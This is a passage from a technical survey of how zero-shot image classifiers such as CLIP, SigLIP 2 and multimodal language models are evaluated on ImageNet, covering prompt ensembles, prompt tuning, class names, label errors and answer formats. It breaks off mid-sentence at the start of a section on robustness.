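Random text scored as well as the descriptions, so most of the gain must come from averaging over many prompt variations and not from the descriptions' content. If the content mattered, scoring each class by its best-matching description should work at least as well as averaging. In another experiment over eleven datasets, this method reached 54.74% accuracy, compared with 56.05% for averaging and 55.01% for the plain template.

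Averaging the text vectors from many prompts probably helps because each wording shifts the vector in an accidental direction, and these shifts cancel out. The variation has to pass through the text encoder, however. When Roth and colleagues added random noise directly to the class vectors, accuracy never rose above that of the plain template.

Random words and characters also outperformed hand-written templates, scoring 56.31% over the eleven datasets, compared with 55.58% for an average of 30 templates drawn at random from OpenAI's 80. On ImageNet-R, random text raised accuracy from 65.97% to 67.31%, while GPT-3's descriptions lowered it to 65.12%.

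The meaning of the descriptions still has some effect, since swapping them between classes lowered accuracy below that of the plain template. Adding one general word for the whole dataset helped more than any list of details. When the researchers asked GPT-3 what a dataset's classes had in common and put the answer in the prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle", average accuracy rose to 58.96%. On EuroSAT it rose from 40.78% to 48.86%. Accuracy on ImageNet did not improve, because its classes have little in common and GPT-3 could only suggest words like "object", which the researchers discarded.

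Descriptions and random text also worked better together than separately, and combining them with the general word brought the average to 60.21%. With two other CLIP models, descriptions alone beat random text by 0.2 and 0.6 points. The experiment did not test the longer sentences that Pratt and colleagues used, which could carry more useful information. But any claim that better descriptions improve a classifier now needs a comparison with the same number of random ones.

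### Prompts learned from labelled images

None of these methods uses labelled images from the target dataset, including *AutoCLIP* (2023), which weights the templates differently for each image. Prompt learning does need labelled images, so its results are not zero-shot, even though the image and text encoders stay frozen.

Zhou and colleagues introduced the best-known method for learning prompts, Context Optimization (CoOp). It replaces the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors and keeps the class name as ordinary text at the end of the prompt. By default there are 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, or 8,192 in all. Each training step computes the class probabilities for some labelled images, measures the error, and adjusts only those numbers to reduce it.

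CoOp, which learns a prompt from labelled images, beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets when given 16 images per class. Zhou and colleagues report that 160 labelled images raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 37.56% to 83.53%. The gain on ImageNet was smaller. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP scored 58.18% with one template, 60.41% with an average of templates, and 62.95% with a prompt learned from 16,000 labelled images.

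The prompt vectors that CoOp learns do not correspond to words. Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to the vectors learned on ImageNet and found "potd", "that", "filmed" and "fruit" among them. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) treats this as an open problem, since one cannot directly see how the meaning of such a prompt has changed.

*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that a prompt CoOp learns on some classes of a dataset does not carry over to the dataset's other classes. It proposes a small network that computes a vector from each image and adds it to the prompt, but that network also trains on labelled images. A template like "a photo of a {label}." avoids this problem because it isn't fitted to particular classes.

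### Choosing prompts on the validation set

Trying many templates on labelled images and keeping the best is also a way of learning a prompt from labels, only slower. Radford and colleagues did something close to this with CLIP. They acknowledge that they "repeatedly queried performance on full validation sets" while developing it, and that having thousands of labelled examples is unrealistic for a truly zero-shot task. Zhou and colleagues describe OpenAI's selected ImageNet templates as "extensively tuned on ImageNet".

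Such tuning can inflate a score through luck. The best of several prompts is partly the one that happens to suit these particular test images. For K prompts fixed in advance and n test images, a standard statistical bound limits the average overstatement to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2n}}$$

Choosing the best of 80 prompts by their test scores can inflate accuracy through overfitting by at most 0.7 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 3.6 points on the 1,692 test images of the texture dataset DTD. These bounds do not cover repeatedly writing new prompts in response to earlier scores, which can cause more overfitting.

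Chance seems to have little effect on how prompts rank on ImageNet as a whole. Volkov and colleagues also scored their eight single prompts on ImageNet's training photographs, and with SigLIP 2, all eight ranked in the same order as on the validation set.

Choosing a separate prompt for each class is more likely to inflate the score, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. With eight prompts, the bound on this inflation is 14 points per class. When Volkov and colleagues used the validation labels to choose the best prompt for each class, SigLIP 2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 89.96%, which they present as an upper limit and not as a zero-shot result. Some of the gain may be real, since different classes may suit different wordings, but some is clearly accidental. The best template for "polecat" was "a origami polecat", with 84% accuracy against 52% for the next best,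 though the dataset has no origami polecats. Only 32% of the images in that class are correctly labeled, so the template probably won by matching the mislabeled images.

Tuning also gives the developer information that an ordinary user would not have, even if no luck is involved. The resulting score measures what the model can do once someone has used labels to find good wording. A user with only a list of class names may get lower accuracy, as the three prompts for Caltech101 illustrate. This applies beyond ImageNet. OpenAI's *Prompts for Image Classification* gives separate class names and templates for 26 other datasets, including several alternative names for some facial expressions.

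A similar concern applies to the shifted test sets. OpenAI's 80 templates include "a tattoo of a {label}" and one for origami, and both words were search terms used to collect ImageNet-R. Other templates mention graffiti, sculptures and video games. These templates fit ImageNet-R's pictures much better than ImageNet's photographs, and evaluators use the same 80 on both. It is unclear whether the people who wrote the templates had ImageNet-R in mind.

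Reusing a fixed list of prompts reduces the problem for later models. *Clipstral* applies the 80 templates from 2021 to every model it compares on the ImageNet family, so no model gets wording tuned to it. But developers can still use the validation labels in another way, by choosing training data or settings based on their effect on zero-shot ImageNet accuracy.

An honest protocol would settle the following before anyone looks at a test label:

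- The templates, the class names and the rule for combining several prompts, all written from a description of the dataset and not from its labelled images.
- The version of the model, which developers would choose by its results on other datasets.
- The number of labelled images available for any tuning. These should be separate from the test set, and the tuned score should not count as zero-shot.
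- A set of alternative prompts, so that the result comes with a range as well as a single figure.

*A Disease-Centric Vision-Language Foundation Model for Precision Oncology in Kidney Cancer* (2025) uses 100 prompts for each of two classes, such as benign and malignant. For its main result, the paper scores each class by its highest similarity over the 100 prompts. To measure how much the result depends on wording, it also draws one prompt per class at random, scores that pair, and repeats the draw many times. The random draws are closer to the situation of a doctor who has to write one prompt and has no labelled scans to test it on.

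## Class names, answer lists and label errors in ImageNet

A prompt template needs a class name, and many datasets supply poor ones. Most label their images with numbers and include a file that maps each number to an English name. Flowers102 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, were released without this file, so nobody could test a zero-shot model on them without finding the names elsewhere.

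### Better names for the same classes

The WordNet entries behind ImageNet's classes often list several terms, such as "diaper, nappy, napkin", and the same word can appear in two entries. Two classes are called "crane", and two others have "maillot" in their names, one for dancers' tights and one for a woman's one-piece swimsuit.

CLIP's published code contains a list of ImageNet class names that OpenAI rewrote, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. They used OpenCLIP to measure how the rewritten names affected individual classes, then replaced some of OpenAI's names with their own.

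| Earlier name | Accuracy | New name | Accuracy | Who renamed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorrel | 0% | common sorrel horse | 98% | OpenAI |
| bluetick | 0% | Bluetick Coonhound | 78% | OpenAI |
| rock beauty, Holocanthus tricolor | 22% | rock beauty fish | 96% | OpenAI |
| notebook, notebook computer | 16% | notebook computer | 66% | OpenAI |
| canoe | 48% | kayak | 100% | Kisel and colleagues |
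| coffeemaker | 48% | coffeepot | 84% | Kisel and colleagues |
| espresso machine | 50% | espresso machine (unchanged) | 72% | Kisel and colleagues |

In ImageNet, "sorrel" is a colour of horse, but the word more often means a plant. OpenCLIP classified none of the sorrel images correctly until the prompt mentioned a horse. Only the prompt changed, so the 0% score was no evidence that the model could not recognise these horses.

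Other new names change what the class means. All 50 validation images in the class "canoe" show kayaks, so the name "kayak" gets them all right, but the training images for that class are mostly canoes. Nobody could guess the better name without looking at the validation images. Kisel and colleagues found their names by trial and error, so these gains are open to the same objection as prompts tuned on the validation set.

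The espresso machine class gained 22 points without a new name, because "coffeemaker" had become "coffeepot" and the model presumably assigned fewer pictures of espresso machines to it. The effect of a name therefore depends on the other names in the list. The 50-point gain for "notebook computer" may have come partly at the expense of the separate class "laptop".

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, chose class names without looking at test images. They asked ChatGPT for synonyms of each class name and counted how often each one appeared in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. They put the most common name into the prompt. For example, they replaced "cash machine" with "ATM", which is ten times as common in LAION. A filter removed synonyms that the text encoder placed closer to another class,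 such as "big cat" for a tiger.

With an OpenCLIP model and OpenAI's templates, this raised the average over eight datasets from 62.6% to 66.0%. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.6% on Flowers102 and from 51.5% to 57.5% on EuroSAT, but only from 62.9% to 63.6% on ImageNet. One likely reason for the small gain on ImageNet is that the comparison started from OpenAI's list, which, according to Parashar and colleagues, took a year to write by hand.

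Giving classes common names cannot make up for missing training data. CLIP scores below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, including "night snake". Parashar and colleagues found that accuracy on a class rises strongly with the number of LAION captions that mention the class.

### Longer and shorter answer lists

A zero-shot classifier picks the class name most similar to the image, so adding an incorrect name to the candidate label set can never turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it can do the opposite. Accuracy on a fixed set of images can therefore only stay the same or fall as more such names are added.

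Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) measured the fall in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*. They used CIFAR100, a set of very small photographs in 100 classes, which form 20 groups of five, such as insects or flowers. A CLIP model with a ResNet-101 image encoder averaged 68.3% when it had to choose only among the five names in an image's own group. The researchers then started with one group and added the others one at a time, both images and names, and measured accuracy at every stage. Their score averages the stages over many random orders s of the N groups:

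$$\text{Acc-E} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Acc}\left(V_{s_1}\cup\dots\cup V_{s_i}\right)$$

Here V<sub>s₁</sub> is the first group in the order, V<sub>s₂</sub> the next, and so on. This score was 55.4%, a drop of 12.9 points. A stronger CLIP model's score dropped 7.1 points, from 79.7% to 72.6%. Because the average includes the early stages, when the lists are short, it understates the loss on the full list of 100 names.

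In a separate test, Ren and colleagues kept the images fixed and added only class names. A mid-sized CLIP model classified 81.2% of the insect photographs correctly when choosing from five insect names, and 57.0% once the other 95 names were on the list. The average loss over the stages of adding names was 21 points for medium-sized mammals and half a point for flowers. Adding just three names chosen to confuse the model could also reduce accuracy severely. They attribute the losses to text vectors that lie too close together, so that a new name can easily score higher than the right one.

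On two groupings of ImageNet classes, adding class names lowered accuracy by an average of only 2.7 points, probably because fewer classes in one group were easily confused with classes in another. The drop was 15.3 points when the added names came from five other datasets. CLIP's 76.2% therefore applies to one list of 1,000 names, and a user with a different list should expect a different figure even on the same photographs. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are easier than ImageNet in this respect because their lists have only 200 classes.

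Evaluators can also reword the list of class names to suit a test set. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers did this for the shifted test sets by building a new CLIP classifier from each dataset's own class names, instead of pooling the scores of related ImageNet classes. A picture of a person could then match "person" directly. The change raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, but nearly all of the gain came from a few datasets. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 2.3 points, even though its designers had chosen classes that overlap closely with ImageNet's.

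A supervised ImageNet model cannot change its answer list, because training fixed its 1,000 outputs. Some of CLIP's advantage on these sets can therefore come from being able to choose the list. That helps users, but it is different from recognising unfamiliar pictures.

ImageNet's own list also contains overlapping names, and *Flaws of ImageNet* identifies 151 such classes in 48 groups. Some classes include others (an African elephant is also a "tusker"), some are parts of others (a space bar is part of a keyboard), and some mean the same thing. OpenCLIP scored 73.5% on these classes and 86.6% on the rest. When Kisel and colleagues ran it on the training photographs labelled "laptop", it classified 44.6% of them as "notebook" and 35.8% as "laptop". Better vision would not fix this, because the two words now mean the same thing.

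### Errors in the labels

The crowd workers who checked ImageNet's photographs only had to confirm that the named object was in the picture, and they saw no alternative labels. If a photograph showed a desk, a keyboard and a mouse, its label depended mostly on which search query had returned it.

Many images in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class do not match the class name. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, but the class also contains wild cats from South America and many tigers, although "tiger" is a separate class. OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of the class's training images as "tiger", 57.2% as "tabby cat" and only 6.9% as "tiger cat".

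Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) reassessed ImageNet's validation labels in *Are we done with ImageNet?* They kept the original label for the roughly half of images where six models all agreed with it, and had five people review each of the others. They found several valid labels for about 15% of the images and left about 6% unlabelled as ambiguous. Their ReaL accuracy (short for "reassessed labels") counts a prediction as correct if it matches any valid label.

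Beyer and colleagues found that gains in accuracy on the original labels had become a weaker guide to gains in ReaL accuracy. Some recent models even had higher ReaL accuracy than the original labels did when those were scored as predictions. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) summarises a later study of the remaining errors on images with several labels. Nearly half were valid alternative answers, but about 40% were mistakes that human reviewers could easily spot.

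Correcting the labels is itself error-prone. Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier relabelling projects and found that several projects had reviewed 57.2% of the validation images, but the images on which every reviewing project agreed made up only 33% of the validation set. They also confirmed that 797 validation images have exact copies in the training set, always under a different label. Removing all exact duplicates raised the accuracy of OpenCLIP by 0.7 points and of EfficientNetV2, a supervised network, by 1.0.

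### The relabelling of March 2026

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 31,250 validation images from 625 of the 1,000 classes. Trained annotators marked every ImageNet class they could see in each image. They found more than one valid label on 37.9% of the images and none on 4.3%. The remaining 57.8% had exactly one, which differed from the original label on 1,894 images.

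Their score extends ReaL accuracy. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the model's answer for image i, and L<sub>i</sub> the set of valid labels. The answer counts as correct if

$$p_i \in L_i^{*} \quad\text{or}\quad L_i=\varnothing$$

where L<sub>i</sub>* is L<sub>i</sub> together with any equivalent classes, such as "laptop" for "notebook computer". The researchers applied the same equivalences when scoring models on the original labels.

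The table compares two supervised models with the largest SigLIP 2 model and two multimodal language models, which take text and images as input and generate text. EVA-02 was the most accurate ImageNet classifier in a widely used public ranking. The last two columns cover images with a single new label.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change | Old and new label agree | Old and new label differ |
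|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (supervised) | 90.13% | 90.04% | −0.1 | 96.37% | 26.82% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (supervised) | 88.17% | 88.91% | +0.7 | 95.05% | 27.24% |
| SigLIP 2, largest (zero-shot) | 84.14% | 87.12% | +3.0 | 92.55% | 33.90% |
| GPT-4o (multimodal) | 76.40% | 82.36% | +6.0 | 86.12% | 38.28% |
| Qwen3-VL (multimodal) | 68.74% | 76.68% | +7.9 | 77.79% | 37.91% |

EVA-02's lead over SigLIP 2 shrank from 6.0 points to 2.9. EVA-02 remained the most accurate model overall, but it was less accurate than SigLIP 2 and the multimodal models on the images where the old and new labels differ.

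The likely reason is that supervised models learn ImageNet's labelling errors and conventions along with its classes. If tigers are labelled "tiger cat" in the training set, a model trained on it learns to make the same mistake, which counts as correct on the validation set because the labels there came from a similar process. A model can also learn which of several objects in a cluttered photograph usually determines the label. SigLIP 2 and GPT-4o were not trained to classify images with these labels, so they have less opportunity to learn such patterns.

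Figures published by Kisel and colleagues allow a more direct check. They report the share of images that each model gets right under both the original labels and the annotators' labels. Subtracting this share from the model's accuracy on the original labels gives the share of images where the model chose an original label that the annotators had rejected. The annotators rejected the original label but found another valid one on 2,972 images, including those with several labels. EVA-02 gave the rejected label on about 61% of them, SigLIP 2 on 48% and GPT-4o on 38%. The figures for SigLIP 2 and GPT-4o are also high, because many rejected labels are easy mistakes to make and some may have been right after all. But the 13-point difference between EVA-02 and SigLIP 2 is what one would expect if EVA-02 had learned the errors in the original labels.

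### How far to trust the new labels

The annotators could see the 20 classes that a model ranked as most likely, which helped them remember the 1,000 options but may have steered their choices. If that model was similar to SigLIP 2, its suggestions could have favoured SigLIP 2 over EVA-02.

The new labels also contain many errors. In a second round, annotators rechecked the images with rejected labels. They saw the old label, the new label and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 in random order, without knowing which was which. When an image had one new label and GPT-4o had given a valid answer that disagreed with it, they judged the new label completely wrong in 50.6% of cases. These images made up about half of the 1,894 in the last column of the table, so roughly a quarter of those corrections were wrong.

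Images without a valid label counted as correct for every model, which raised all the scores on the new labels. Without those images, EVA-02 scores 89.6% and SigLIP 2 scores 86.5%, a gap of 3.1 points instead of 2.9.

The researchers left out most wild animals because non-experts find them hard to label, but they tested the models on 159 images from four weasel-family classes that an expert had labelled for *Flaws of ImageNet*. EVA-02's accuracy rose from 73.6% on the original labels to 80.5% on the expert's, and SigLIP 2's rose from 67.9% to 91.8%. But the set is tiny, and the researchers had renamed the "black-footed ferret" class "domestic ferret" because only one of its 50 validation images shows the wild species. A corrected name can help SigLIP 2 but not EVA-02, which can only use what it learned from the training images.

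In August 2026 the same group addressed two of these problems in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). They relabelled all 50,000 validation images, including the wild animals, and excluded images without a valid label from the scores. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, counting the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class, and that 33.3% of images had several valid labels. The pattern was the same as in March. EVA-02 gained 0.05 points, SigLIP 2 gained 2.25 and GPT-5.4, a newer multimodal model, gained 5.10. On the 2,763 images where a single new label differs from the old one, EVA-02 scored 35.6%, SigLIP 2 42.6% and GPT-5.4 46.1%.

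Annotators again saw model predictions, from OpenCLIP in the main phase, so this objection still applies. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge it and add that their annotators share a European background and are not wildlife experts.

They also scored models against four earlier sets of corrected labels. The table shows ReaL and two others from 2020: Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues relabelled 20,000 of the validation images, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues relabelled 10,000. It omits a 2021 set by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, which covers only 5,440 images. On those images, EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 falls from 23 points to 17 with the new labels. Each score excludes images that have no valid label in the set used.

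| Labels | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all 50,000 images | 90.7% | 71.3% | 19.4 |
| ReaL | 91.4% | 77.5% | 13.9 |
| Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues | 96.3% | 78.2% | 18.1 |
| Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues | 84.7% | 73.9% | 10.9 |
| August 2026 | 91.4% | 77.6% | 13.7 |

EVA-02's score in the table varies by almost 12 points depending on who corrected the labels. Differences between the images explain little of this variation, since the model scores between 90.7% and 90.8% on the original labels of both 2020 subsets. The gap between the two models shrinks under every set of corrections, but the reduction ranges from 1.3 to 8.6 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

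Accepting any of several labels also makes the test more lenient. To restore a test with one right answer, Volkov and colleagues cut out 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one labelled object. SigLIP 2 scored 78.9% on these crops and EVA-02 scored 77.8%, although EVA-02 had scored higher on whole images. Cropping may have hurt EVA-02 more because it trained on whole photographs, so the result does not show how much of the change comes from the labels and how much from the cropping.

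The shifted test sets probably have label errors too. To estimate how many, Volkov and colleagues took images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer and counted how often that answer differed from the label. On ImageNet's validation set, with corrected labels, it differed for 2% to 5% of these images, depending on the classes included. The rate was 5.0% on ImageNet-R, 9.0% on ObjectNet, 11.2% on ImageNetV2, 13.4% on ImageNet-Sketch and 14.8% on ImageNet-A. Treating the excess over the ImageNet rate as mislabelled images gives at least 436 errors among ImageNetV2's 10,000 images and 433 among ImageNet-A's 7,500.

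They call these figures lower bounds, but that is true only if the two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on the shifted images than on ordinary photographs. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only photographs that other classifiers had misclassified.

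## Scoring multimodal language models on the same task

CLIP can only choose from a given list of class names, but a multimodal language model such as GPT-4o writes its answer as text, which need not match any class. For example, when shown a photograph that ImageNet labels "lens cap", Qwen3-VL answered "camera lens", which is not one of the 1,000 classes. How an evaluator handles such answers can change a model's score by tens of percentage points.

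Many of these models contain a CLIP-type image encoder. A small network, the connector, converts the encoder's output into a form that a language model can process together with the user's question. Researchers can therefore compare a multimodal model with its own image encoder.

### Three answer formats

In their March 2026 study, Kisel and colleagues compared three formats.

With free description, the evaluator asks the model for the most specific label that fits the main object, giving examples such as "golden retriever puppy" but no class list. A separate text encoder turns the model's answer into a vector, and the evaluator picks the class with the closest vector. Each class vector is the average of the vectors for the class name in several templates, as in CLIP's prompt ensemble.

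In multiple-choice scoring, the prompt lists a few class names marked with letters, one of them correct, and the model replies with a letter. The study used four options. The wrong options, called distractors, can be random classes or ones that are easily confused with the correct class.

In the full-list format, the prompt contains all 1,000 class names, and the model must return the one that best describes the main object. The evaluator ignores capitalization and counts any answer that matches no name as wrong. This format is the closest to CLIP's task, but the prompt is long. *Revisiting MLLMs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts the list at more than 10,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models process), while some older models could take only 4,096.

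InternVL3.5 returned a name that was not on the list for 0.9% of images, GPT-4o for 5.3%, Qwen3-VL for 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. Kisel and colleagues repaired these answers by using a text encoder to find the nearest name on the list. Judged by their new labels, and leaving out images with no valid label, the repair gave a correct class for 40% of LLaVA-OneVision's off-list answers and 23% of GPT-4o's.

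### How much the format changes the score

The table shows accuracy against ImageNet's original labels on the 31,250 images of that study.

| Model | Full list | Full list with repair | Free description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

InternVL3.5 beat LLaVA-OneVision by 21 points when given the full list of allowed names, but trailed it by 3 points in free description. The repair recovers only half of LLaVA-OneVision's deficit, so the long list itself probably lowers that model's accuracy. GPT-4o handles the list well and seems to benefit from knowing which names are allowed.

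Free-description scores also depend on the text encoder used to interpret the answers. Across three encoders, with and without templates, Qwen3-VL scored between 57.7% and 68.7%, and GPT-4o between 63.9% and 70.9%. The researchers picked the best encoder for each model by its accuracy on these same images, so the free-description and repaired scores are slightly inflated, like those of a prompt tuned on the validation set.

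Asking a model for a class's number instead of its name can greatly reduce its accuracy. On a sample of 625 images, one per class, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy with the full list fell from 42.6% to 7.7%, and GPT-4o's fell from 74.2% to 70.2%.

Multiple choice gives much higher scores. The next table uses the same 625 images. "Similar names" distractors are the classes whose names BERT, a language model, rated closest to the correct one. "Often confused" distractors are classes that EVA-02, the supervised ImageNet model, tends to mix up with the correct one.

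| Model | Full list | Random distractors | Similar names | Often confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 99.3% | 88.6% | 79.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 63.7% | 99.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 64.2% | 99.3% | 93.1% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 99.6% | 95.9% | 90.7% |

The 32-point gap between GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision almost disappears with random distractors. Kisel and colleagues say harder distractors lower accuracy by 10 to 15 points, but the drop ranged from 9 points for GPT-4o to 19 for LLaVA-OneVision.

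Random distractors also hide labelling errors. Annotators had rejected the original label on 88 of the 625 images, but GPT-4o chose the original label 99.6% of the time, so it must have picked nearly all of the rejected labels. This was presumably because the other three options were even less plausible.

### Several images in one request

Evaluators often put several images into one request to save money. This made little difference to GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, but LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy with the full list fell from 42.6% at one image per request to 34.9% at five and 27.2% at ten.

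The order of the images matters even for the stronger models. Kisel and colleagues took ten images from each class and sent them in batches of ten, either mixed at random or grouped by class. Grouping by class raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%. The models tended to give every image in a grouped batch the same label, so the easy images helped them with the hard ones. An evaluator who works through a dataset one class at a time could inflate scores this way by accident.

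### Why earlier studies disagreed

Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, found that multimodal models were far less accurate than CLIP. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the exact class name. GPT-4 Turbo scored 60.6% on ImageNet when the prompt listed all the class names and 48.5% when it didn't, while a large CLIP model scored 74.8% with a single prompt template. LLaVA-1.5, which uses that CLIP model as its image encoder, scored 22.8% without the list.

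Later that year, Liu and colleagues found that the best multimodal language models had caught up with CLIP-type models. They had both kinds of model choose from the same 26 names, the correct one and 25 random distractors. On ImageNet, Qwen2-VL scored 97.4%, OpenAI's CLIP 96.3% and SigLIP 97.7%.

The answer formats explain much of this conflict. A CLIP model that is right about 76% of the time among 1,000 names can trail another model by at most 4 points when it scores 96% on multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues also tried distractors with similar names, which lowered every model's score by only about 2 points, and Qwen2-VL still scored between CLIP and SigLIP. But objects with similar names can be easy to tell apart in pictures. For example, the names closest to "lens cap" include "swimming cap" and "shower cap".

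Qwen2-VL scored much lower on a test that used the full list of classes. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) measured 55.5% for the version with 72 billion parameters, compared with 84.4% for an OpenCLIP model. The version that scored 97.4% with 26 options was smaller, with about 8 billion parameters. Ramachandran and colleagues put several images into each request, which may have hurt some models, although they saw no significant loss from it in general.

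Hard multiple-choice questions also show a gap. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) kept the test difficult by using an OpenCLIP model to find the four wrong names that best matched each image. On a flower dataset, OpenAI's CLIP scored 75.2% when choosing among all 102 names and 78.3% when choosing among five.

Three researchers tested 15 multimodal models on ImageNet and on datasets of flowers, pets and food. Molmo averaged 68.4%, against 86.7% for its image encoder, a CLIP model. Qwen2-VL did best but was 4.6 points behind its encoder. The choice of distractors probably did not cause this gap, since names that mislead one CLIP-type model are likely to mislead others. All three also worked on the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, so the two results are not fully independent.

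The March 2026 results are consistent with them. Even in its best format, Qwen3-VL was 14.6 points less accurate on the original labels than the SigLIP 2 model its image encoder is based on. The 2026 relabelling narrows that gap to about 10 points.

CLIP loses this advantage when it has no list of classes and must instead retrieve a description from a large collection of texts. In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) found that 13 multimodal models did better than CLIP with retrieval but worse than CLIP with a fixed list. *Large Multimodal Models as General In Context Classifiers* (2026) reports that multimodal models also do better than CLIP-type models without a class list when the prompt includes example images with labels that the model itself guesses and refines.

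### Why multimodal models trail their image encoders

Scoring accounts for about half of the gap between LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP that Zhang and colleagues found. To prevent stray answers, they computed the probability that the model would write each class name and took the highest. They also corrected for names that are likely whatever the picture shows, using the score

$$t\,P(\text{name}\mid\text{image, prompt})+(1-t)\,P(\text{name}\mid\text{prompt})$$

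When t is greater than 1, this formula penalises names that the model would favour without the image. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 22.8% to 47.6%, still 27 points below CLIP. Rewording the prompt changed the result by about 3 points at most. The method takes a lot of compute because it requires a separate calculation for each of the 1,000 names.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was too little training data linking images to class names. They offered three pieces of evidence:

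- The information survives inside the model. A linear probe on the last layer of LLaVA-1.5 reached 77.1% on ImageNet, compared with 85.2% for one on CLIP's features.
- Training can bring it out. After training on ImageNet's labelled images, with only the connector's weights allowed to change, LLaVA-1.5 scored 85.7%.
- Accuracy follows exposure. LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.7% on classes whose names occurred more than 10,000 times in its training data and 3.0% on those with fewer than 10 occurrences. CLIP's accuracy showed no such pattern.

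The first two results depend on ImageNet's training labels, so they are not zero-shot. They show that the language model has access to the image information, but not why it fails to use it. The third result is closer to an explanation, but common names also have an advantage when the model answers freely, because a model that writes "dog" for a Norfolk terrier fails an exact-name test even if it could identify the breed.

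An experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem because the options spell out the names. They added 49,000 food-related examples to LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 fine-tuning examples. Accuracy rose by 6.1 points on ImageNet's food classes and by 3.3 points on the other classes, which supports the idea that exposure matters.

The choice of language model also affects accuracy. When Liu and colleagues replaced LLaVA-1.5's language model, Vicuna, with the newer Qwen2 and kept the training data the same, average accuracy on four general datasets rose from 75.3% to 86.0%. They also tested the two language models without images, using written descriptions that left out the class name. Qwen2 picked the right class 90.7% of the time and Vicuna 70.7%. For "sorrel", the horse colour that also confused OpenCLIP, Qwen2 scored 78% and Vicuna 16%.

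Ghosh and colleagues found a similar gain of 7.5 points from switching to Qwen2. Unfreezing the language model during training on image captions added another 5.5 points. Too little exposure to class names is therefore only part of the explanation, and a better language model can make up for some of that lack of exposure.

### Newer models and the shifted test sets

Results for the newest models are scarce. Kisel and colleagues left out GPT-5 because of problems with OpenAI's API. The August 2026 relabelling study included GPT-5.4, but scored it on all 1,000 classes, so its score is not comparable with GPT-4o's from March.

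I found no results on the shifted test sets for GPT-5, Gemini 3, Qwen3-VL or their successors. The most useful figures come from Ramachandran and colleagues, who tested models from 2024 and 2025 with the full list of class names and chose each model's prompt using a small set of labelled images.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 84.4% | 78.3% | 93.8% | 73.2% |
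| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 71.6% | 84.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 75.8% | 82.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 54.5% | 70.4% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 47.0% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5% | 49.4% | 66.3% | 51.2% |

GPT-4o trails OpenCLIP by 6 to 9 points on all four sets, so the gap does not grow much on unusual images. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while every other model scored lower, so differences of a few points may be noise. o4-mini's score is probably too low, because its accuracy improved when the researchers sent fewer images per request.

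Liu and colleagues also included ObjectNet, the set of photos of household objects in odd positions. LLaVA-OneVision scored 88.0% there, and SigLIP, its image encoder, scored 85.7%. Both models chose from 26 names with random distractors, so the result does not show that LLaVA-OneVision would keep its lead with all 313 ObjectNet names.

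## How robustness is calculated, and against which reference

A more accurate classifier usually does better on every test set, including shifted ones, so researchers measuring robustness have to separate a model's general accuracy from its ability to handle a change in the images. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 75% on a shifted test set, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

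### Accuracy on the line

The standard method relies on a regularity that Taori and colleagues found when they plotted the accuracy of 78 supervised ImageNet models, from AlexNet onwards, against their accuracy on ImageNetV2. Once they rescaled both axes, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The rescaling uses the logit function,

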